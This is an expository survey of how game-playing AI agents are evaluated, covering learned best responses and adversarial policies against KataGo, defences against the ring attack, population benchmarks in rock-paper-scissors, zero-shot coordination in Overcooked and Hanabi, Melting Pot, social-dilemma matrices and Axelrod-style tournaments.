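If an opponent trained to beat a frozen agent wins consistently, the weakness is real, and anyone with a copy of both can reproduce it. If the opponent loses, it may have learned badly, and the agent may look safer than it is. Training such an opponent is the most direct check on a sample of policies because it searches for the policy missing from the payoff matrix. Wright used this method on an equilibrium among simulated traders, and AlphaStar's exploiters did something similar during training. Researchers have since used it against finished agents that seemed almost unbeatable.

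### Learning a best response

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general version of the test, called approximate best response. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to beat a frozen opponent, as in PSRO, but the paper's learner combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by exploring promising sequences of moves. In self-play, the search models the opponent as a copy of the searcher. Here, it uses the frozen agent's network to predict the agent's moves, so it can find moves that would fail against a good player but work against this one. In card games, it also calculates from the agent's bets which hidden cards the agent probably holds.

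Like regret within a sample, the result is only a lower bound on exploitability, and how far it falls short depends on the learner. Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with four betting options, using simple policies whose exploitability they could work out exactly. They compared their method with local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call from then on. The figures are in big blinds per game:

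| Frozen policy | True exploitability | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always folds** | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| **Always calls** | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| **Acts at random** | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each method missed about a third of one policy's exploitability and almost none of the other's. Since both give lower bounds, an analyst can run both and keep the higher figure.

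A failed attack doesn't prove that an agent is unbeatable. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent in the style of AlphaZero and attacked it at several stages of training. The attack succeeded against the agent at 50,000 training steps but failed at 100,000 or more. Yet even the finished agent couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so it was presumably still beatable. The researchers suspect that the attacker never won a game by chance and so had no wins to learn from.

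They also point out that exploitability is a poor measure of an agent's strength. A strong chess player who loses to one line of play is just as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness.

One attack on a Go agent worked however much the agent searched, although the weakness took longer to find when the agent searched more. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. The attacker did not pass until the board was nearly full. The agent predicted that it would win, but the computer's scoring rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, so the attacker won. You could reasonably call this a dispute about scoring instead of a weakness at Go.

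### Beating KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in KataGo that no scoring rule can explain. KataGo learned by self-play and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attackers could run its network on any position but could not read its weights.

The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, as in approximate best response. The untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so training starts with an early, weaker version. Once the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version, and then to versions that search with more visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

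The first attacker trained for 20.4 days on one V100 graphics chip, using 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. It beat KataGo without search in 99.9 percent of games, using another scoring trick. It claimed one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed as if it had won, the attacker passed too, and the territory with enemy stones in it didn't count. KataGo had trained with these scoring rules, so unfamiliar rules don't explain its losses. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

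They repeated the training against the fixed program, and the new attacker found something much more serious. It induces KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save itself by capturing the group inside. Instead, it usually rates its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until one move before. This attacker took about 2,223 GPU days to train. It always used 600 visits per move, and it also beat the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing:

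| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 100% | 1,000 |
| **4,096** | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| **1 million** | 82% | 50 |
| **10 million** | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that, with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

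The attacker also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played before. Those rates are low partly because its search kept predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. People can adapt better, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The trick worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

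Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle. With only KataGo and an amateur in the sample, KataGo dominates. Adding the attacker ends that dominance. Suppose the attacker beats KataGo 97 percent of the time and always loses to the amateur, who always loses to KataGo. By the calculation used for the cycle of three Go programs, the equilibrium gives KataGo and the attacker 34 percent each and the amateur 32 percent.

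This is also an exception to the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rarer as skill increases. Their picture may still describe players who try to play well in general, but the attacker learned to beat one program, and its skill at ordinary play hardly mattered.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against an updated version, even when that version used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the attacker used a slightly changed ring attack to beat the same version in 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

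Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for a year or more.
- They ran nine rounds in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training against each other. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
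- They trained a new program with a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore fail to see a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

For each defence, they trained new attackers against the finished program. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's, including any earlier attacker it started from:

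| Defender | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| **After nine rounds, last attacker in the series** | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| **After nine rounds, separately trained attacker** | 512 | 81% | 5% |
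| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

On the same accounting, the original attack used 10 percent of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues had estimated 14 percent.

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo and beat it in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, with 6 percent of its compute. This attacker led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board kept it from capturing back. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

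The defender still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, and the attackers still beat the earlier defenders, so the nine rounds did not cycle as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors. But each time, the attacker found a new variation that the defender hadn't learned to handle. Training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited the number of rounds. The defence also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the version trained through all nine rounds lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended original.

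The agent did become harder to exploit when it searched deeply. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

The transformer result needs more care because the attacker used more compute than the transformer. Even with equal compute, an attacker could win half its games by copying the defender. But most of the attacker's compute had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting it took about 409 GPU days, compared with 563 to train the transformer. The attacker's strategy also shows that it was exploiting a weakness instead of simply playing better Go, and a human expert could reproduce the attack. Even without adaptation, the original attacker beat the transformer in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

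Convolutional networks therefore don't fully explain the weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, one of KataGo's developers suggests that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them properly. The size of the ring, the group inside it and the stones outside can vary in a vast number of ways. Each attacker probably settles on one or two variations that work, so fixing those leaves the network vulnerable to others.

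In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a better result by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the mixed network 24 percent of the time. But they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network. The defended versions of KataGo also did well against the original attacker, but not against a new one trained to beat them.

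### Strong opponents and unusual ones

KataGo's record against strong players was correct and predicted its results against other players of the usual kind, but it gave no bound on how badly KataGo could do against an unusual opponent. Adding more strong players to the evaluation would not have helped, because none of them tried to set up the ring.

A single exploit also barely changes an agent's average win rate. If an agent beats each of 100 strong opponents 99 percent of the time, adding an opponent that it beats only 3 percent of the time lowers its average to about 98 percent, while its lowest win rate against any opponent falls from 99 to 3 percent.

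Two agents that are roughly even in direct matches can differ greatly in how easy they are to exploit. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compared two agents that play Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. ByteRL, the reigning champion, chooses each move with a neural network and no search. Rubin's agent samples possible hands and decks for the opponent and searches for a good turn against them. Two versions of this agent won 50.5 and 56.6 percent of games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained opponents against each frozen agent until the opponents stopped improving. These opponents won 90.1 percent of games against ByteRL, but only 61.9 and 69.3 percent against two versions of the search agent.

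The matches and the attacks used different settings. In the attacks, for example, the search agent knew which cards were in its opponent's deck. The percentages are also lower bounds, so part of the gap could exist because a searching agent is harder to learn against, not because it has fewer weaknesses. Still, the match results did not indicate a difference this large.

One reply is that a terrible worst case matters little if you almost never meet it. KataGo had been available since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. For someone who wants a practice partner, KataGo's average performance is a better guide than its result against one strange opponent. Timbers and colleagues' comparison of the strong chess player with the one who always resigns supports this.

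The reply works as long as opponents don't choose their strategy with this agent in mind. Once a weakness is public, anyone who gains by winning has a reason to exploit it, so attacks on it stop being rare. After the ring attack became known, people used it to beat several other leading programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. If a quarter of opponents had such an attack, the agent in the example above would win 75 percent of its games instead of 99. An average over past opponents can't predict how many future ones will use the attack.

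### Average and worst case in rock-paper-scissors

Some benchmarks report both an average and a worst case. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes one built from the 43 programs later used to test policies written as code. In a single throw, random play is unexploitable. Over 1,000 throws, a player can do much better than random play by detecting patterns in an opponent's choices, but reacting to those patterns can make the player predictable too.

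Twenty-five of the 43 programs were competition entries from around 2000. The organisers supplied the other 18 and made some weak on purpose. One always plays rock, another follows the digits of pi, and another plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last throw. The strongest entries predict the opponent's next throw in many ways and switch to whichever has worked best.

If $P$ is the set of programs and $u(\pi,b)$ is the average number of points that player $\pi$ gains in a match against program $b$, the two measures are

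$$\text{average}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{b \in P} u(\pi,b), \qquad \text{worst loss}(\pi) = -\min_{b \in P} u(\pi,b).$$

The benchmark's overall score is the average minus the worst loss. The table combines its results with later ones from *Code-Space Response Oracles*:

| Player | Average | Worst loss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greenberg** (competition program) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| **Iocaine Powder** (competition program) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
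| **Network trained on the 43 programs and a copy of itself** | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| **Chinchilla 70B** (language model) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| **Regret minimization** | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| **Gemma 3 27B** (language model) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| **Programs revised by a language model** | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| **Programs evolved with AlphaEvolve** | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| **Random play** | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
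| **Q-learning, remembering 10 throws** | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| **PSRO with neural networks** | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

None of the learning methods matched the two competition winners, which were more than 20 years old. The language models, which had no training for the game, predicted the opponent's next throw from the history and played whatever would beat it. A Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters scored far higher overall (155.2) than one with 400 million (−212.9). The regret minimizer shifted towards simple rules that had worked so far, such as beating the opponent's last throw.

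Random play can't have an expected loss of 9.3 points against any opponent. That figure is the worst of 43 noisy averages, some of which are bound to fall below zero. The Q-learner's results look much like those of random play. It is hard to exploit within this population, but it also gains nothing from weak opponents.

The overall score weights the average and the worst loss equally, though other weightings are possible. Gemma averages 142.7 points more than the evolved programs, but its worst loss is 42 points larger. You would prefer the evolved programs only if you cared at least 3.4 times as much about the worst loss as about the average. Gemma is the better choice for a player who expects ordinary opponents, but it may not be for one who expects opponents to look for weaknesses.

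Both measures also depend on which programs are in the population. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network against all 43, and it averaged about 220 points per match. When they trained it on 33 and tested it on the other 10, it averaged only 120 to 130. The third-placed network in the table was trained against the same 43 programs used to score it, and part of its training was to predict which program it was facing. Its average against unfamiliar opponents could therefore be much lower.

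To check the worst losses, the researchers trained eight learners against each of the 43 programs, using two algorithms, each with four memory lengths, and kept the best result. On average, a program lost 316 points to the opponent in the population that beat it most heavily and 420 to the best trained learner. Testing against the population therefore revealed only about three quarters of the loss that trained opponents could inflict, and a better learner might have inflicted more.

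## What changes when agents can gain by cooperating?

Two people meet in a narrow corridor. If both step to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass each other and earn 1 each. Otherwise they collide and earn 0. Both stepping left is an equilibrium, and so is both stepping right. Self-play will probably settle on one of the two, but separate training runs may settle on different ones. A policy from a left-stepping run then collides with every partner from a right-stepping run.

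In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and an equilibrium policy earns at least that value on average against any opponent, including opponents nobody sampled. This guarantee need not hold when agents can gain by cooperating. In the corridor, two left-steppers have zero exploitability in the full game, yet either would earn nothing with a right-stepper. Choosing a side at random earns 0.5 on average with any partner, half of what a coordinated pair earns.

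Equilibria can also differ in value. If passing on the left gave each agent a reward of 2 and passing on the right gave each a reward of 1, two agents who both passed on the right would still be in equilibrium, because either would collide with the other by switching alone.

We therefore can't infer from low exploitability how well a policy will do with an unfamiliar partner. Researchers have to test it with partners, and the result depends on which partners they choose. A policy that always steps left averages 0.9 if nine in ten partners step left, and 0.1 if only one in ten does.

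### Training with a varied pool of partners

Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first. Many researchers study it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a joint reward for each soup they deliver. Agents trained by self-play often get in a new partner's way in this game, much as the laser tag agents did worse with partners from other training runs.

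Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple remedy called fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
3. Train a new agent with all 96 saved policies as partners, without letting the partners learn.

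Partners trained from different random seeds behave differently, and their earlier checkpoints add less skilled partners to the pool without extra training. Because the partners never change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Training all the agents together would work less well, because agents with a shared reward tend to become alike.

The table shows average deliveries per game with partners that were not in the training pool:

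| Test partner | Fictitious co-play | Without earlier checkpoints | Without checkpoints, but with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imitation of human play** | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| **Other self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the weaker partners cut deliveries by more than a third in every test. Varying the networks' design made up for part of the loss but added nothing when the pool already included the checkpoints.

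Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average, and people preferred that agent to every alternative. One alternative had trained with a model that imitated human players, but that model learned from half of a data set with only five human games per kitchen. People stand still much of the time, and the beginners in the fictitious co-play pool often do too, but a self-play agent rarely meets a partner who does.

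The pool can still lack a type of partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play agents all learn to make onion soup, so the pool contains no partner that favors tomatoes. When a human who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the fictitious co-play agent spoils it. More seeds wouldn't help, because onion soup takes fewer moves in every run. The paper's solution is to add partners with preferences of their own.

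Other methods look for different conventions directly. CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains each new partner to score well with itself but badly with the earlier ones. A policy could meet that goal by detecting an unfamiliar partner and not cooperating, which would make it useless for training. CoMeDi therefore also requires each policy to play well from positions that mixed teams have reached. In a user study, people scored slightly higher with the CoMeDi agent than with an expert human (p = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead learns a model that generates partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human data.

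### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the trouble agents have with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked arises because the partner leads the agent into situations it has never seen. This is a simpler explanation than the assumption behind all the methods above, which is that the partners' conventions clash.

A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which turns on a numbered light. Whichever button she presses, Bob could identify the animal from whether the light's number is even or odd. But if his training partner always pressed the same buttons, he may fail when a new partner presses others.

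To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues recorded situations that arose when agents from different runs played together. They then continued each agent's self-play from those situations, still without training any two agents together. Scores with partners from other runs rose sharply in the three kitchens where strangers had done badly:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | With other runs | Added situations: with itself | With other runs |
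|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The recorded situations came from the same ten agents that later tested each other, so completely new partners might be harder to coordinate with. A high score in the original Overcooked can reflect wide experience instead of an ability to handle different conventions, so Gessler and colleagues built a new version in which cooks have hidden information and must sometimes agree on a signal while playing. In this version, the added situations were not enough.

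Varying the kitchens can also widen an agent's experience. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single agent by self-play alone in many kitchens and found that it cooperated with new partners in new kitchens. This suggests that an agent can learn to cooperate with strangers without training with a population.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents with both varied partners and varied environments. In a task where two agents must meet at the same goal, an agent trained by self-play with varied goal locations did well in new locations with familiar partners. With new partners, it scored only about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a pool of partners. In Overcooked, the combined method did best when paired with agents from other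 runs, imitations of human players and 73 real people, although the people played in only two kitchens.

The partner pool doesn't explain the whole gain. The combined agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, and removing this part clearly lowered its scores. Its partners also weren't unusually varied. On a measure of how much partners' actions differ in the same situation, its pool scored 0.299 in the five standard kitchens, compared with 0.309 for fictitious co-play and 0.429 for CoMeDi.

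### Rankings with different test partners

The order of the methods doesn't always stay the same when the test partners change. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, compared five training methods using humans and three sets of artificial partners. HSP is the method that adds partners with their own preferences, MEP rewards variety within the pool, and COLE keeps adding to its pool during training. The table shows each method's rank:

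| Kitchen and test partners | HSP | MEP | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination Ring: humans** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
| **ZSC-Eval partners** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| **Imitations of humans** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| **Self-play agents** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| **Counter Circuit: humans** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | |
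| **ZSC-Eval partners** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| **Imitations of humans** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| **Self-play agents** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

Self-play came last with every set of partners, so the claim that it does worst is fairly secure, but the order of the other four methods is uncertain. In Counter Circuit, the method that ranked best with human partners ranked second worst with self-play agents. Excluding self-play changes the correlation between those two rankings from 0.10 to −0.8.

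Wang and colleagues make test partners by training agents with extra rewards for particular behaviours, such as using a certain ingredient. They then choose partners that call for different responses, since two partners can behave differently and still need the same kind of help. They divide an agent's score with each partner by the score of the best teammate found for that partner, so an agent that scores 60 when the best teammate scores 80 gets 0.75. Rankings from these partners matched the human rankings best overall, but with only five methods and two kitchens, a single swap in the ranking changes the correlation noticeably. The test can also miss preferences that the researchers didn't think of when they chose which behaviours to reward.

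Many studies still generate their test partners the same way as their training partners. For example, *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 self-play partners and tests it with a separate set produced by the same procedure. The test partners are therefore new to the agent but similar in kind to those it trained with.

The newest results come from policies that language models write as programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write and test a program that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The model could test its program only with copies of that program or with partners it wrote itself. In all six kitchens of OvercookedV2, programs from separate sessions worked together better than policies from earlier methods. In one kitchen where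 partners must agree on a signal during play, the best earlier method averaged 6 points across runs, while programs by the four main models averaged 155 to 172.

Chirra and colleagues also paired programs written by different models, some from competing companies. These mixed pairs outscored the best earlier results for agents trained with the same method. The models may have learned similar habits from similar training data, which would help them cooperate with each other but not necessarily with other partners. Memorised solutions seem unlikely to explain all of the results, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also did well in two new ones.

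Results in Hanabi show how much a ranking can depend on the partner. In this card game, players see everyone's cards but their own, give each other a limited number of hints, and share a score of up to 25. One set of test bots learned from human games, and another bot follows written conventions that human players use to interpret hints.

| Policy | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
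|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play with strong randomness** | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Program by Claude Fable 5.1** | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| **The same model, given the conventions** | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program** | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning discourages players from reading private meanings into each other's moves. It slightly outscores Fable's program with bots trained on human games, but scores about a third as much with the convention bot. Giving Fable the written conventions raises its score with the bot that follows them but lowers it with the others. The network in the last row learns by self-play while imitating some of the choices of a program that knows the conventions. It does well with all three kinds of partner, though three is a small sample.

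### Melting Pot's unfamiliar populations

Overcooked and Hanabi give both players the same reward. Melting Pot, a set of tests introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), also includes games in which players' interests partly conflict. In one, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless someone spends time cleaning a river.

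Each test combines a familiar game with a background population, a group of policies that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents are called the focal population. If $F$ is the set of places they fill, their score is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} \mathbb{E}[R_i],$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of player $i$. Background players' rewards don't count, so agents can score well by exploiting them. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the background players' rewards separately to reveal this.

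Melting Pot tests agents in different mixtures because a designer may not know how common they will be once deployed. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the unfamiliar ones. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to adapt to local customs. A universalization test uses copies of one policy for all the agents. An agent that never cleans a shared river might do well as a visitor among cleaners, but fail this test because nobody would clean.

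The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 tests. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own reward. Training scores alone would not have revealed this. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same separation between agents and strangers. The background populations that supply the strangers are samples too, so passing every test shows only that an agent can handle the strangers the test designers created.

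### Reading a social dilemma off trained agents

In the berry game, nobody has a button marked "cooperate". To compare such games with the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers often use a method that Joel Leibo and others introduced in 2017. They measure some behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks others, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between are left out. The researchers then pair policies from the two groups and average their rewards in a 2-by-2 matrix:

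| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $R$ | $S$ |
| **Defect** | $T$ | $P$ |

The matrix is a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if a player does better by defecting when the other cooperates ($T > R$), when the other defects ($P > S$), or in both cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting in both cases. In a Stag Hunt, $R > T$ and $P > S$, so each player wants to do what the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but mutual cooperation gives each player a higher reward.

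The choice of thresholds can determine which of these games appears. One example is a population of three policies that play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, whose payoffs are in the first row of the table below. One policy always cooperates, one always defects, and the third, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move.

Suppose the measure is how often a policy defects against an opponent that plays at random. The three policies score 0, 1 and 0.45, and anything above 0.8 counts as defecting. If cooperative means below 0.2, Tit for Tat is left out. If it means below 0.5, Tit for Tat joins the cooperators, and each cooperator in the matrix is equally likely to be either policy. Against the defector, Tit for Tat loses 5 once and 3 nine times, an average of −3.2 per round, while the defector averages −2.7. The average payoffs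 per round are:

| Cooperative means | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.2** | −1 | −5 | 0 | −3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Below 0.5** | −1 | −4.1 | −1.35 | −3 | Stag Hunt |

The policies are the same in both matrices, but the first suggests that defecting is always best, while the second suggests that players who trust each other have no reason to defect. Anyone who publishes such a matrix should therefore also show the results under other thresholds.

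Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, applied the method to eight variants of a Stag Hunt on a 5-by-5 grid. Each of two agents earns 25 if they reach the stag together, 2 for reaching a plant, and −1 for reaching the stag alone. The variants differ in whether the agents' starting positions, the stag's starting position and the stag's movement are fixed or random. In five variants, agents learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they settled almost entirely on plants, and neither longer training nor other settings helped.

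The stag moved at random in all three of these variants. Yasir and colleagues blame the complexity of the environment, but the number of random features doesn't fully explain the pattern. Agents failed to hunt when only the stag's movement was random, but succeeded when its starting point was random too.

To check that hunting was possible, the researchers first trained agents without any reward for plants and then restored it. These agents earned much more. They became the cooperative group, and the ordinary agents became the defecting group. The table shows the first player's payoffs, together with how likely the partner must be to hunt before hunting pays, which follows from them:

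| Random features | Both hunt | Hunts, partner forages | Forages, partner hunts | Both forage | Hunting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag's movement** | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| **Movement, agents' start** | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| **Movement, both starts** | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three games are Stag Hunts, and the ordinary agents had settled on the worse equilibrium, foraging. Yasir and colleagues call this equilibrium "risk-dominant", a term that usually means the better choice when the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage. By that definition, hunting is risk-dominant in every row, so the risk shown in the matrix can't explain why the agents foraged. A more likely reason is that two untrained agents rarely reach a randomly moving stag together, so they seldom learn how large the reward for hunting is.

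The labels also hide a lot of variation. An average of 8.38 means two "hunters" catch the stag together in only about 28 to 36 percent of episodes. The matrix has no row for an agent that waits to see whether its partner is heading for the stag. Such an agent could do about as well as the others in both columns, which would largely remove the dilemma.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for Tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980 and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Researchers submitted programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and every program played every other. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest total score in both tournaments.

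Tit for Tat won without ever outscoring its opponent in a match, since it never defects more often than the opponent does. It cooperated throughout with programs that were willing to cooperate and lost little to those that weren't, while aggressive programs did badly against each other.

The three policies above are enough to show how much this depends on the entrants. The table gives their average payoffs over all matches, including one against a copy of themselves:

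| Entrants | Always cooperate | Tit for Tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One of each** | −2.33 | −1.73 | −1.90 |
| **Two that always cooperate, one of each other** | −2.00 | −1.55 | −1.43 |

A second unconditional cooperator gives the defector another easy victim, and Tit for Tat loses first place.

Axelrod found the same sensitivity in his own results. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if it had been entered. Someone submitted it to the second, where it finished 24th because other entrants exploited its tolerance of single defections. Tit for Tat was more robust. When Axelrod recalculated the second tournament with six different weightings of the entrants, it came first in five and second in the other.

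The outcome changed more drastically in a 2004 rerun, when a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that recognised each other by their opening moves. Some then sacrificed their own scores to raise those of their teammates, which took the top places ahead of Tit for Tat. Without these helpers, any one of the winners would have done much worse.

Letting programs inspect each other didn't necessarily produce better strategies. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

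### Strategies that can read each other

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces the code with ordinary text. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. A language model reads both players' written strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. The players then swap roles. An amount $v$ is worth $\ln(1+v)$, so the dictator loses 0.68 by sharing, while the recipient gains 3.43. Receiving one share therefore offsets the loss from giving about five.

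The first tournament had nine strategies. Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, came first with 59.06 points. Cooperation Coalition, which takes from anyone who exploits others or is generous to exploiters, came second with 59.01. Chivalry, which treats others as they would treat someone who always shares, scored 57.65. Always sharing scored 48.08 and always taking scored 40.43. Two other language models agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

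Six of the nine strategies were weakly dominated. For example, Cooperation Coalition did at least as well against every entrant as the strategy of always taking, and better against some. But no strategy can weakly dominate every possible alternative. For any strategy $s$, someone could write an opponent that takes from players whose text is exactly $s$ and shares with everyone else. Against that opponent, a version of $s$ with one word changed but the same meaning would earn 3.43 more than $s$.

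Adding entrants to a sample can always end a strategy's dominance, and here at least one possible entrant certainly would. Against a strategy that shares only with those who always take, always taking would earn 7.55 and Cooperation Coalition only 4.11. The tournament's ban on secret handshakes excludes some strategies that react to an opponent's wording, so its dominance results depend on the entry rules as well as the entrants.

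Which agent finishes first also depends on the pool. Chivalry and Cooperation Coalition take from each other because they differ in how they treat players who always share. Without Chivalry, Cooperation Coalition would score 54.89 points and Mirror 52.19, even though the remaining agents would make the same decisions.

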